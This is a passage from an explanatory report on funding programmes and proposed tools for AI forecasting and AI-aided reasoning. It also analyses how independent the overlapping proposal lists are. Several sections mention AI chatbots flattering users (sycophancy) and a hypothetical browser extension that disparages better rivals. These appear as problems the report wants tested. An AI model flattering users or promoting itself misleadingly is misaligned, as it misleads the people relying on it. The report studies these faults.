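$$0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.33.$$

The statement is then about a third of a lie, or 330,000 microlies if "micro" means a millionth, as usual. But a strict evaluator could count only the worst interpretation and score it as a whole lie, while a charitable one could count only the best and score it as 0.02 of a lie.

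Answer length also matters. If the chatbot adds nine plainly true sentences, its total stays at 0.33 but its average per sentence falls to 0.033. Ranking chatbots by average would therefore reward padding, while ranking them by total would reward answers too short to be useful.

To automate the scoring, people would first score a small set of statements and explain their reasons. A model would then use these examples to score answers from public chatbots. Developers could also train their systems to do well on the metric. The brief acknowledges that people won't always want such a pedantic chatbot, and suggests that it could reason pedantically in private before giving the user a more casual summary. The summary might bring back some of the imprecision, so evaluators would need to score it too.

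### What the entrants built

Entrants submitted nine projects, and three winners shared $10,000. One was Symphronesis, which highlights the passages of a LessWrong post that readers dispute in the comments. Another looks for research papers with errors serious enough to justify retraction. The third, Squaretable, uses a model to suggest options and weighted factors for a decision, then calculates a score for each option.

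None of the winning projects was an example from the brief. Oliver Habryka came closer with a prompt to make GPT-4.5 argue back, and Chen gave him credit for trying one of the brief's ideas directly. Tilman Bayer used a Gemini model to look for cruxes in a series of debates between two *New York Times* columnists, and Evan Hadfield built a platform where simulated participants make suggestions and vote on them. Afterwards Chen wasn't sure the organisers had made great use of the brief. One participant had asked whether projects had to fit its categories, which they did not.

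The judges had little time to find out whether any of the tools improved people's thinking, the question Stuhlmüller had asked at the start. They watched short demonstrations and asked questions, and Chen admits in the Manifund write-up that this favoured flashy presentations over usable products. He was pleased that the makers of the fraud detector had run it on 100 papers, rather than only one or two where it worked. But Squaretable won even though its own maker didn't seem to think the model's results were that good.

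Readers who later tried the tools had mixed results. One commented on the Manifund write-up that the fraud detector gave a paper a 90% retraction score, then 85% on a second run, while apparently rating most of the paper as fine. Chen replied that people at a hackathon are trying to get something that works at all. Another reader said that using Claude with Habryka's prompt had changed his mind about how to write a section of a paper. Someone else found that the prompt made Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers longer and worse.

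Eight hours is enough for one or two people to write a good prompt or a browser extension, but not to recruit many users. The brief therefore lets participants use AI models in place of people, to play both sides of a disagreement, vote on notes and grade each other's sycophancy. Participants can then demonstrate a tool the same day, but somebody still has to find out whether real people respond the same way. Chen saw no clear path from the demonstrations to products in regular use.

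### Three months instead of a day

According to notes on Manifold's site from conversations during and after the hackathon, money was less of a problem than in other new fields, but the field lacked projects ready for funding and founders to run them. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) tried to produce both. Its twelve-week fellowship ran from 14 July to 3 October 2025 and paid each participant $25,000 to $50,000 in total. Fellows could work in a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area, get advice from experts, and present their work to possible funders at the end. FLF also offered to help some of them start organisations.

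FLF wanted tools that help people keep track of what is happening, make decisions they stand behind, and act together, but its call doesn't list particular products. The call gives much more weight to coordination than the hackathon brief does. FLF hoped that such tools could defuse races between rivals and stop small groups with narrow interests from exploiting larger, less organised ones. Small groups could use the same tools, but they can already coordinate fairly well by talking, so larger groups may have more to gain.

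Three months is long enough for a fellow to try a prototype on real users and rebuild it, but too short to score forecasts about the following year or to earn the kind of reputation that Finnveden thinks an institution needs. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, someone writing for FLF said that several of the projects were still going after the deadline, in several cases with FLF's support, and that FLF was considering more fellowships but hadn't decided.

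### FLF's 2026 competition

On 4 June 2026, FLF announced a competition with about $200,000 in prizes. *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* (Sourbut and Jacobson, 2026) explains that FLF wanted methods for using AI to build trustworthy collections of evidence that other people can check and extend. Entrants had about six weeks and three test cases. The first was the origin of COVID-19, which two debaters had argued about for 15 hours before expert judges. The second was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole. Few people dispute the answer, but it is difficult to show what it depends on. The third was whether eggs are good for you, a question so vague that much of the work is deciding what to ask.

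Sourbut and Jacobson divide the work into three layers. "Ingestion" extracts claims from sources and records who made them. "Structure" shows which claims support which others. "Assessment" helps a reader decide what to believe, for example by finding cruxes, double-counted evidence, and missing perspectives.

Double counting can make an enormous difference. Six statistical analyses of the COVID evidence gave results that spanned 23 orders of magnitude. To see how a gap like that could start, suppose that five reports each make a laboratory leak ten times more likely relative to a natural origin. If they are independent, together they multiply the odds by $10^5$, or 100,000. If all five rely on the same anonymous official, they multiply the odds by only 10. (This is a made-up illustration, not a diagnosis of those six analyses.)

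FLF's *Judging Criteria* come closer to answering Stuhlmüller's question than the hackathon did. Under these criteria, judges should first see what an ordinary AI research tool produces on the same question, because an entry has to be meaningfully better. They should also run the tool on something they are curious about, not just read its description. Other criteria include whether another team could build on the results and whether the method holds up when sources are deliberately misleading. Scoring still relies on the judges' impressions. They have no answer key for COVID, and on black holes a tool could look good just by repeating the accepted conclusion.

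A note added on 1 October 2026 to the page for FLF's competition *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* announces more than $200,000 in awards. The competition kept much of Argument Parser and Crux Finder, and also required that other people be able to reuse a finished analysis. It did not ask for tests of chatbots' sycophancy, or for coordination tools, which the fellowship did ask for. Forecasting appears only in a footnote, as a possible next step for winners.

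## Coefficient Giving's call for AI forecasting and sound-reasoning projects

Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8–10 million through its call, forty to fifty times the prize money in FLF's competition. It expected to give a typical project $100,000 to $1 million over six months to two years, so it could have funded between eight and a hundred projects. Unlike a twelve-week fellowship, a two-year grant is also long enough to score forecasts about the following year.

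Coefficient Giving's initial application asked for a description of up to 300 words, and it advised people to spend no more than four hours on the form. It would then judge how likely a project was to succeed and how much it would improve high-stakes decisions if it did. It mainly meant decisions by lawmakers, senior officials, and the scientists and executives of AI and biotechnology firms. Evidence that such people wanted the product would help an application but wasn't required. Applicants didn't have to work on catastrophic risks or even agree that they were urgent. Tereick and Prieto thought some of the best forecasting proposals might come from experts in weather or supply chains.

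The call covers two areas, AI for forecasting and AI for sound reasoning. Coefficient Giving was more certain about what it wanted in forecasting and expected to fund more projects there.

### Accurate and relevant forecasts

Coefficient Giving wanted AI to make forecasts more accurate and more relevant. It would measure accuracy with the Brier score or another *proper scoring rule* (one that rewards honest probabilities). Such rules reward calibration, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. They also reward informativeness, meaning high probabilities for the events that happen and low ones for the rest.

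Suppose that 50 of 100 events happen. Someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but tells nobody anything, and scores 0.25. A better forecaster gives 80% to one group of 50 events, of which 40 happen, and 20% to the other group, of which 10 happen. She is also calibrated, and scores 0.16. If she had said 95% and 5% instead, she would have told the events apart equally well but overstated her confidence, and her score would have been

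$$0.25 - 0.09 + 0.0225 = 0.1825.$$

Here 0.25 is the score for always saying 50%, $0.09 = (0.8-0.5)^2$ is her improvement from telling the events apart, and $0.0225 = (0.95-0.8)^2$ is her penalty for overconfidence.

A relevant forecast is about something that affects many people, and it helps somebody decide what to do. A rise in a candidate's chance of winning an election from 45% to 60% matters to millions of people, but few of them will know what to do differently. Tereick and Prieto prefer conditional forecasts, such as emissions under a particular carbon tax, and detailed ones, such as how many hurricanes will hit a particular region.

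Some people who work on forecasting seem to agree about this in their comments on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, wrote that conditional policy forecasts are often the most helpful kind for decision-makers. Another commenter, who has investigated forecasting grants for the charity Founders Pledge, knew of no important institution that could usefully respond differently to forecasts of 63% and 65%.

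The most relevant forecasts can be the hardest to check. A forecast of emissions under a carbon tax can't be scored if the government never passes the tax, and if it does, nobody can observe what emissions would have been without it. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead people about the tax's effect. Governments may be more likely to tax carbon when emissions are already falling, in which case low emissions would tend to accompany the tax even if it didn't cause them. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses this difference between conditional and causal questions. It also reports that when FRI tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

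### From a vague question to a forecast

Suppose a health minister asks what the overall effect would be of making companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences. (The example is made up.) She mostly cares about the risk of an engineered pandemic, which is difficult to forecast directly. As Coefficient Giving points out, there is a lot of historical data about recessions but practically none about engineered pandemics. It therefore wanted tools for *question decomposition*, which would break her question into parts that forecasters can answer and later check:

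- If the law passes this year, what share of DNA orders will companies check in 2028?
- If inspectors send out 100 disguised orders for dangerous sequences that year, how many will the companies fill?
- How many days will the checks add to an ordinary laboratory's order?
- What will these figures be if the law doesn't pass?

An *AI forecaster* would put probabilities or estimates on the answers. A *model builder* would then combine them in a diagram of causes or a short computer program, which other people could inspect and change. (SquiggleAI, from Gooen's institute, already writes such programs.) Suppose the forecast is that companies will fill 10 of the 100 disguised orders with the law and 50 without it. The program might multiply the chances that somebody tries to buy dangerous DNA, that the order gets through, and that the buyer then causes a pandemic. The law changes only the second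 number, from 50% to 10%, so it appears to remove four fifths of the risk.

That is right only if refused buyers give up instead of ordering from a country without the law. None of the four questions covers this, so the minister could get the wrong answer even if every forecast were accurate. Coefficient Giving also wanted tools for scenario planning, and one of these might catch the problem. The minister would describe the future she has in mind, and the tool would suggest events and decisions that could lead there, perhaps including a buyer who turns to a foreign supplier. The tool might also simulate the scenario as a wargame, though Tereick and Prieto weren't sure AI was good enough for that yet.

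The minister also needs to know why the system gave its answers. Coefficient Giving thought a good track record often isn't enough to convince decision-makers, and asked for automated *rationales*, which explain a forecast in words. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an essay about FutureSearch's approach, argues that forecasters' reasons and models are often more valuable than their final numbers.

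*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, gives an example. FutureSearch let the writer try its system on a new project to end respiratory infections like the common cold. "Will it succeed?" was too vague, so he asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After five minutes, the system gave a 7% chance for the United States. The reasons it listed included the 200 or more viruses that cause colds, the time needed for trials and approval, and people's likely reluctance to keep using nasal sprays for a mild illness. It also listed the lack of routine US counts of colds, which would make it hard to show that they had halved even if the project made progress. A philanthropist deciding whether to fund the project would need to see these reasons as well as the number, because she should probably ignore the last one. It lowers the chance of proving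 success without making the project any less useful.

Like Finnveden, Coefficient Giving wanted AI to write forecasting questions. Public platforms have fairly few, and many of those have already resolved, which makes them less useful for testing. Coefficient Giving also asked for research on whether training on the AI-written questions makes AI forecasters more accurate.

Finally, Coefficient Giving wanted benchmarks that measure how relevant a forecasting tool is. Anyone proposing another accuracy benchmark had to make a strong case that it would improve on existing ones, such as ForecastBench.

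### What AI companies would leave undone

The sound-reasoning half of the call is based on Tereick and Prieto's prediction that AI companies will fix blatant errors but not subtler biases. They expected companies to focus on tasks that are easy to measure and clearly worth money, which would turn their models into general assistants that can search the web, use a browser and learn on the job. Coefficient Giving assumed companies would make these improvements and wanted to fund what they might not provide.

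Some of the remaining faults are unprofitable to fix, and others make a product more profitable. Users often prefer a chatbot that mildly flatters them, so Tereick and Prieto expected market pressure to keep hindering attempts to remove flattery.

The same reasoning weakens the case for funding AI forecasters. In the call's question-and-answer section, Tereick and Prieto argue that forecasts improve as companies spend more computing power on training, and that general models might match the best human forecasters before 2030 without special training in forecasting. If so, AI companies would supply much of the accuracy anyway. Specialised systems matched the best human forecasters first. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup in September 2026, and that start-ups and hobbyists build the best systems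 by adding their own techniques to general models. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, general models are about six months behind, so outside work on accuracy may not keep its lead for long. Tools for choosing questions and explaining answers look like a better use of charitable money, since a company can sell a good forecaster without learning what a health minister, for example, needs to know.

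### Tests of sound reasoning

Coefficient Giving named four principles that researchers could test. The examples in this table are made up.

| Principle | What to test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Can the AI find false or misleading claims, even in a text written to deceive? | Find the one false figure in a long company report |
| Truthfulness | Are people better informed after using it? | Quiz people on pension rules before and after a conversation |
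| Meta-reasoning | Does its confidence match its accuracy? | Check whether 90% of the answers it is "90% sure" of are right |
| Meta-reasoning | Can it explain its own answers? | Change the reason it gave and ask again |
| Meta-reasoning | Does it know its own biases? | Ask it to predict which topics it will be inconsistent on |
| Consistency | Does wording sway it? | Ask the same question about "tax cuts" and "tax relief" |
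| Consistency | Does it flatter or agree with users? | Give it the same essay from a proud author and from a critic |
| Consistency | Does it obey logic and probability? | Check that "war and recession" never gets a higher probability than "war" |
| Navigating debates | Does it respond sensibly to counterarguments and present each side fairly? | Ask supporters of nuclear power whether it described their view correctly |

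Suppose an AI recommends that a hospital buy scanner A instead of scanner B and, when asked why, says that A is cheaper. To test this explanation, the researchers make A more expensive than B and ask again. If the AI still recommends A, price probably wasn't the deciding factor. This isn't certain, because A might also have been better in some way the AI didn't mention.

Coefficient Giving also invited ideas for measuring how an AI expresses confidence without giving a percentage, for instance by refusing to answer, asking the user to clarify, or referring them to a better source. These responses would be difficult to score because an AI could avoid mistakes on hard questions by refusing them all, but it would then be no help with them. Researchers would have to decide how many refusals are too many.

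Coefficient Giving also invited research into why models fail such tests, and datasets or techniques to improve their performance. It preferred projects that would publish their results somewhere easy to find and add new models as they came out, hoping that developers would compete to improve. It was also open to funding a website that only collected and explained existing benchmarks.

### Tools for sound reasoning

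A *fact-checker* and a *fact-tracer* both start with a claim, look for sources, and then look for those sources' sources, but they tell the user different things. Given the claim that Voltaire said he would defend to the death people's right to say things he disapproved of, a fact-checker would report that there is no evidence he did. A fact-tracer would report that the line comes from a 1906 book by Evelyn Beatrice Hall, who was summing up his attitude. The fact-checker's answer is enough for an editor deciding whether to print the quotation, while the fact-tracer's helps a reader see how the mistake arose and that the sentiment may still describe Voltaire fairly. Coefficient Giving was also interested in Community Notes for places other than X.

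*Argument analysers* resemble the hackathon's Argument Parser, but some versions would also suggest counterarguments or ways to strengthen the argument. The strengthening suggestions would help someone defending a false conclusion as much as someone defending a true one.

*Arbitrators* help people on different sides of a dispute communicate. One kind would read a debate, or a series of articles written in reply to each other, and suggest bets. After reading Anna and Tom's argument about closing the high street to cars, it might propose a bet on whether the shops lose a tenth of their customers in the first six months, which would force both of them to be precise. But Tom's main worry was that the council would never end the trial, which he mentioned only when Crux Finder questioned him privately. A tool that only reads what people have already said could easily suggest a bet on the wrong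 thing.

### The fund closes

Coefficient Giving first promised to accept proposals until at least 30 January 2026, and later moved the deadline to 6 February. On 25 February it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It said it would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to fund fewer projects than planned. The fund has been inactive since 30 March, though Coefficient Giving says it continues to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. It gives no reason for the closure on the fund's page or in the call, and names no project it funded through the call.

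A general shortage of money probably wasn't the reason. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), dated 12 March, reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025 and that nearly every fund had a higher budget for 2026. The letter also describes grantmakers' time as scarce, and the forecasting team had expected to spend most of its grantmaking time on this call, but linking that scarcity to the call would be a guess.

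The closure also affected Sempere, who told readers of his forecasting newsletter in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (2026) that a grant related to the newsletter would not be renewed. Coefficient Giving still includes forecasting and AI for epistemics in a separate call for courses, fellowships and events, according to CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a funding notice posted on 19 March by a research centre at the University of Washington.

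Others have argued about whether the fund should have closed. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, by a forecaster once ranked first on Manifold, welcomes the closure. It estimates that effective altruists have put nearly $100 million into forecasting, and finds no results comparable to the lives saved from malaria or the hens freed from cages. FRI's chief executive shared many of these concerns but replied that forecasts had influenced AI companies and national security officials in ways that FRI mostly can't make public. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it. A commenter from the Swift Centre, which makes forecasts for organisations, thought that most of the money had gone to platforms and research when institutions instead needed help using forecasts in their decisions.

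The call's tools for rationales and question decomposition were meant to help in that way. FRI's chief executive also thinks AI may soon make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper and faster, so even if past grants did poorly, their record may be weak evidence about AI forecasting. It is even weaker evidence about fact-checkers or tests of flattery, which lost the same funding team.

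## Which ideas recur, and how independent the agreement is

Most of the projects Coefficient Giving asked for in its call, including AI forecasters, fact-checkers, argument analysers and tests for flattery, had already appeared on an earlier list. The lists have many authors and advisers in common, so a few people may have been repeating themselves and each other, though several people may also have concluded independently that these were good projects.

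### How often each idea appears

The table covers ten of the twelve lists. The Future Fund's forecasting projects relied on human forecasters, and the Future of Life Foundation's fellowship call names no particular products, so neither has a column. "P" means the author proposes the idea, "M" that the author only mentions it or something close to it, and "A" that the idea is absent. A blank means none of these has been established, so the totals are minimums.

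| Idea | *Truthful AI* | Finnveden, January 2024 | Todd | Gooen | Finnveden, August 2024 | Hackathon brief | *Existential Security* | Leong | Design sketches | Coefficient Giving | Total P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting bots | | P | P | P | P | P | P | | P | P | 8 |
| Truthfulness or sycophancy evaluations | P | P | M | | P | P | P | | P | P | 7 |
| Fact-checks or context notes | | P | | | A | P | P | | P | P | 5 |
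| Question generation | | M | | P | P | A | | | | P | 3 |
| Finding the crux of a disagreement | | A | | | M | P | | P | | P | 3 |
| Detecting manipulative rhetoric | | P | | | P | M | | | P | M | 3 |
| AI research organisations | | P | P | | M | A | | P | | A | 3 |
| Source tracing | | M | | | A | M | | | P | P | 2 |
| Argument mapping | | A | | | M | P | | | M | P | 2 |
| Certification bodies | P | P | | | M | A | | | | A | 2 |
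| Government advice bodies | | P | M | | P | A | | | | M | 2 |
| Legislation | M | P | | M | P | A | | | | A | 2 |
| AI for philosophy | | P | | | M | A | P | | A | A | 2 |

Some of these marks are judgment calls. Evans and colleagues discuss laws on AI truthfulness as an alternative to self-regulation by industry, without choosing between them, so legislation gets an M. Coefficient Giving's arbitrators count as crux finders, although the one it describes in detail only suggests bets. Another reader could reasonably change several totals by one, but forecasting bots and truthfulness evaluations would still have the highest totals.

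These two ideas are on most of the lists, and fact-checks or context notes are on half. Four ideas are on three lists each, and the remaining six are on two. Many ideas outside the table seem to be on only one list. For example, only Finnveden's January list is known to propose surveys about what would make people trust AI, only the hackathon brief includes an Honest Friend, and only the design sketches propose rating the reliability of public figures.

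Every known proposal for certification bodies, government advice bodies or legislation comes from a text that Finnveden wrote or co-wrote. In his August essay for Forethought, he again suggested a non-partisan government agency, adding that instead of doing the research itself, it could check whether other AI systems in government were truth-seeking. He also suggested laws against paying other companies to make their AI systems more favourable to you. So the two proposals counted for legislation both express his view, and were made within eight months of each other.

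### Context notes on any text

In January 2024, Forethought published Finnveden's suggestion that AI could fact-check everything and constantly supply relevant statistics. About a year later, in *Hackathon categories*, Cotton-Barratt, Douglas and Goldhaber started from X's Community Notes instead. They wanted AI to annotate any sentence or paragraph on any website with the information that a crowd of raters would have approved. They split the job into finding information, judging whether it is valid, judging whether people would find it relevant, and displaying it.

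The design sketches reuse the name "Community notes for everything". By then the first bot-written notes had appeared on X, and Forethought could present its proposal as scaling up something that already existed. Tereick and Prieto wrote one sentence about the idea in Coefficient Giving's call, saying that tools applying the Community Notes concept to other domains seemed promising.

The idea clearly passed from the brief to the sketches, since Cotton-Barratt co-wrote the brief and helped to announce the sketches. It is unclear whether it then passed from the sketches to the call. The sketches were announced on 6 February 2026, the call's final deadline for proposals, so the call had already been public for some time. Tereick and Prieto could have got the idea from the brief, from talking to Cotton-Barratt, or from using X.

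The versions also differ over X's rule that people who usually disagree must both approve a note. Finnveden's fact-checker has no raters, the hackathon brief would replace raters with a model, and Forethought would use real readers' ratings to correct a predictor. Tereick and Prieto leave the question open. Someone who likes Community Notes because real opponents have to agree might support only one or two of these versions, even though all are counted together.

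### Truthfulness, from a minimum standard to "pedantic mode"

In 2021, Evans and colleagues wanted industry bodies or governments to enforce a minimum standard of avoiding negligent falsehoods. Finnveden kept certification in his January 2024 list. By August he was asking independent evaluators to publish reports, including the results of lie-detection tests on AI systems, but he did not ask them to certify anything.

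The pedantry metrics in the hackathon brief have no minimum. Cotton-Barratt, Douglas and Goldhaber thought it would be nice to offer people a very precise system as an option. In the design sketches, this option became Forethought's "pedantic mode", which rules out even ambiguous falsehoods.

So in about four years the standard became much stricter, but also voluntary. Under the 2021 proposal, an adjudicator could penalise the hat-selling system in *Truthful AI* for its claim about ultraviolet light after a customer complained. But a company that profits from such claims has little reason to offer pedantic mode voluntarily, and its customers may not know to ask for it. Forethought and Coefficient Giving both hope that public test results will pressure developers instead, which would work best on the large companies whose models get tested.

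All of these versions keep the test, and in an appendix Evans and colleagues explain why statements are convenient to test. Simple software can pick out text from a computer terminal or transcribe speech, and paid workers can check claims that don't depend much on context. By contrast, if an AI system managing a city's power grid or controlling a swarm of drones did harm, often only another sophisticated system could recognise it. If this is right, people looking for a measurable way to improve AI might well choose truthfulness without having read the paper.

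### Shared authors, advisers and employers

Several of the later authors had helped write it. Cotton-Barratt, a joint first author, later co-wrote the hackathon brief and *AI Tools for Existential Security*, and announced the design sketches with Vaintrob and Sourbut. Finnveden, a joint third author, wrote both 2024 essays. Avital Balwit, another of the eight authors, was one of the five people who ran the Future Fund, according to the EA Forum wiki page *Future Fund*.

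Six of the paper's eight authors gave their affiliation as the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University. Gooen has written that he joined FHI in 2017, four years before the paper came out, but this doesn't show that he discussed its ideas with the authors. According to his profile on Forethought's site, Finnveden was a research scholar at FHI before he became a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

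Tereick and Prieto credit Finnveden with "substantial input" into the call and thank thirteen other people, including Cotton-Barratt and Gooen, for discussions and suggestions. When Finnveden recommended forecasting benchmarks in August 2024, he mentioned that the call's funder, Open Philanthropy, had already funded FutureSearch to develop forecasting evaluations.

Carl Shulman didn't write any of the lists, but he influenced at least three of them. Finnveden credits him with many of the ideas in both essays, without saying which, and Todd thanks him in the 80,000 Hours version of his essay for suggesting organisations that use AI to improve epistemics. Forethought and the Future of Life Foundation are also linked through Sourbut, who co-wrote both the announcement of the sketches and the foundation's 2026 competition.

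Leong's list is the main exception. He wrote it alone, and it has no known author or adviser in common with the other lists. But he posted it in June 2025, when most of the others were already public, so he could have read them.

### Counting connected lists once

One way to account for these connections is to count each group of connected lists once. The result depends on what counts as a connection, so each row of this table adds another kind to those in the rows above it.

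| Lists that count as one voice | Forecasting bots | Truthfulness evaluations | Fact-checks or context notes | Finding the crux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (every list counts separately) | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Lists that share an author | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Lists whose authors wrote *Truthful AI* together | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Lists linked by substantial input or by credit to the same person | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

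Forecasting bots are the most popular idea, proposed in eight lists. Finnveden wrote two of these lists, and Cotton-Barratt is connected to three: the hackathon brief, *AI Tools for Existential Security* and the design sketches. (The summary of the sketches names no individual authors, so this relies on the announcement he co-wrote.) The other three come from Todd, Gooen and Coefficient Giving, which makes five sources. Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt wrote *Truthful AI* together, so counting them as one group leaves four. Finnveden's input connects Coefficient Giving to that group, and the credit to Shulman connects Todd to it, so only Gooen remains separate.

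The count for truthfulness evaluations falls even more sharply, from seven lists to two, because *Truthful AI* is one of the seven and shares an author with five of the others. Crux finding appears on only three lists, but its count stays at three, which equals the final count for forecasting bots and exceeds the one for truthfulness evaluations. An idea's total in the first table is therefore a poor guide to how many people came up with it independently.

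The bottom row is probably too strict. Finnveden had substantial input into Coefficient Giving's call, but Tereick and Prieto still had to decide how the funder should spend millions of dollars, and they could have rejected his suggestions. Todd credits Shulman with the general idea, but the details may not all have come from him. If being thanked for a discussion also counted, Gooen would join the group, which would then include every list that proposes forecasting bots. That would mostly reflect the fact that people who work on the same unusual subject talk to each other.

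A standard statistical formula avoids having to decide whether each pair of lists is completely independent or completely connected. Suppose that the authors of $n$ lists each rate an idea, and that any two ratings have a correlation of $\rho$ because the authors share friends, reading and assumptions. The average rating is then about as informative as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

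independent ratings. With eight lists and a correlation of 0.5, this is $8/4.5 \approx 1.8$. Another eight lists from the same circle would raise it only to about 1.9, and no number of further lists could take it above 2. Nobody has measured the correlation between these authors, so 0.5 is just an illustration. But if it is anywhere near that high, we should learn more from one list by somebody outside the circle than from several more by people inside it.

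### One conversation or a shared insight?

Some of the agreement seems to come from people discussing these ideas with each other. The phrase "Community notes for everything" is one sign of this. Another is that the lists share reasons as well as ideas. In August 2024, Finnveden advised readers to avoid problems that industry already had strong incentives to work on, such as making AI systems better agents. Tereick and Prieto based the sound-reasoning half of their call on much the same argument. Finnveden had a part in the call, so its use of this argument shouldn't count as separate confirmation that the argument is right.

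The circle also seems to share ideas about how to support the field. In Manifund's write-up of the hackathon, Chen recalls that he and Stuhlmüller considered a grants programme or a fellowship before settling on a one-day event. Within a year, other organisations had launched one of each. There is no evidence that those organisations got the idea from this conversation, and grants and fellowships are common. Still, if the same people keep discussing the same options, an idea that none of them thinks of could easily be missing from every list.

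But connected people don't always agree. Balwit co-wrote *Truthful AI* and then helped run the Future Fund, yet none of the fund's forecasting projects used AI to make the forecasts. Finnveden proposed certification and legislation in January 2024, but neither is in the call he advised on. This suggests people in the circle choose among each other's ideas. The connections may also partly result from agreement, since researchers tend to write papers with people who already agree with them.

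People outside the circle have had some of the same ideas. X's Community Notes existed before any of these authors proposed extending it. Tereick and Prieto cite AI forecasting systems from 2023 and 2024 by Schoenegger and colleagues and by Halawi and colleagues, as well as entries in a Metaculus competition for bots. They also mention a fairly large literature on sycophancy.

This shows that people with other aims also found these projects worth attempting, but it doesn't establish the lists' claim that the projects are the best use of time or money for somebody worried about transformative AI. A researcher might build a forecasting bot because it makes a good paper, and a company might build one to sell forecasts.

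Gooen's essay, *My current claims and cruxes on LLM forecasting*, is probably the best evidence of partly independent agreement on forecasting bots. He wrote as the head of a forecasting institute and thought his vision was more ambitious than others he had seen discussed. He also suggested that AI could write and resolve forecasting questions, two months before Finnveden recommended it. But Finnveden's August essay lists Gooen's under previous work, so their agreement about question generation may not be independent.

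The repetition seems to be decent evidence that forecasting bots and truthfulness evaluations appeal to well-informed people who share certain assumptions about AI, but it is much weaker evidence that people with different assumptions would choose them.

Asking outsiders for their own lists before showing them these would help show how independent the agreement is. The Future Fund's competition came closest to this, but the fund picked the winners itself, and in 2022 most people had never used a capable chatbot. The proposals Coefficient Giving received would be more informative, because it also encouraged software developers and people with experience of fact-checking sites and wikis to apply. However, it has not named even the proposals it funded.

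## Where the lists disagree

Several of the lists give conflicting advice about which versions of AI forecasters and tests of truthfulness to build, whom they should serve, and whether building them is safe. People who want both tools can still disagree on these points.

### What will last

In Forethought's August 2024 essay, Finnveden predicts that a lot of work on AI reasoning won't matter after a couple of years. One reason is the "bitter lesson" in AI research, that methods exploiting more computing power tend to overtake methods that build in human knowledge. For example, an expert might write a ten-step procedure for forecasting elections, and the next model might do better without it. The other is that companies with far more money may do the same job better. So Finnveden looks for projects that more computing power won't make redundant and that industry has little reason to take on.

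Todd's rule, in the version of his essay on the 80,000 Hours site, is to build something useful that improves as AI becomes more capable. This rule is easier to satisfy. A fact-checker that always uses the best available model will improve with each release, but so will competing fact-checkers, and users may eventually ask the model directly.

*AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), from Forethought, considers what happens when AI does much of the research and development. Two years earlier, the main obstacle to good reasoning tools was model quality. Forethought thinks today's models could probably run many useful tools that don't exist because nobody has put in the work. If AI can do that work too, Forethought expects the scarce things to be justified trust and ways to check hard answers. Coding agents are so good partly because developers can run the code to see whether it works. There is no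 such test for a clarification of a philosophical concept, which may satisfy readers without making anything clearer.

Here is how three projects might do by each standard:

| Project | Would it survive more computing power and commercial competition? | Would it provide justified trust or a check on hard answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking browser extension | Probably not | Only if many people use it and it deserves their trust |
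| Fixed set of forecasting questions | Not for long | Mostly not, because outcomes are easy to check |
| Independent evaluator | Yes, if it keeps renewing its tests | Trust, yes; hard answers, only partly |

The extension's code and prompts would soon be obsolete, but its reputation might last. Building a good misinformation tracker currently takes editorial judgment and subject knowledge, which Forethought thinks responsible people have more of. Automation would let others, including people with a political agenda, build one by spending money on computing power. Forethought therefore sees a stronger case for getting trustworthy trackers into use early. That only helps if people install them, and hardly any browser extensions become popular. A mediocre extension that became popular could do harm, for instance by recommending itself and disparaging better rivals.

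A fixed set of 400 questions about 2026 stops being a fair test once new models are trained on news from 2026. Finnveden would rather automate writing and resolving questions, so that cheaper computing produces more of them. Forethought's argument makes even this look less urgent, because forecasts are fairly easy to score and investors probably already want better ones.

However, Forethought also recommends collecting data that people can only produce at human speed, such as recordings of researchers' discussions. By the same reasoning, a question set might keep its value if it included people's dated forecasts and the reasons they gave. In 2030, AI could write any number of questions about 2027, but it couldn't reliably recover what well-informed people had expected in 2027 unless someone had written it down.

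The independent evaluator does best by both standards. More computing power won't make a company an impartial judge of its own product. Forethought suggests public evaluation as a compromise for organisations with good incentives but little money, since testing tools could cost less than building them.

But an evaluator can't look up the answer to an open question in philosophy either. It might use AI to judge AI, and Forethought worries that subtle errors could then compound from one system to the next. A simple model shows what this depends on. Let $b_n$ be the bias of the $n$th system in percentage points, $r$ the proportion of it that the next system inherits, and $e$ the new bias added each time:

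$$b_{n+1} = r\,b_n + e.$$

Suppose the process starts without bias and each round adds 1 point of new bias ($e=1$). If each system inherits half of the previous one's bias ($r=0.5$), the total never goes above 2 points. If each system amplifies the bias it inherits by a fifth ($r=1.2$), the total reaches about 26 points after ten rounds. Nobody can measure $r$ directly for questions without known answers, and Forethought says it has no clear picture of a solution.

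This bottleneck may be less severe than Forethought expects. In the comments on *AI for epistemics*, a LessWrong post, one participant expects language models' general reasoning to improve because developers are trying several ways to help them monitor their own thinking better. Another doubts that current training methods will work well outside mathematics and coding, where feedback is plentiful.

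People who expect transformative AI very soon should probably give Finnveden's durability test less weight. A browser extension that is useful for two years has lasted long enough if the most important decisions are made in that time. Finnveden also allows that short-lived projects can teach people skills they will use on later models, and can show AI companies and governments what is coming.

### The public or the people in charge

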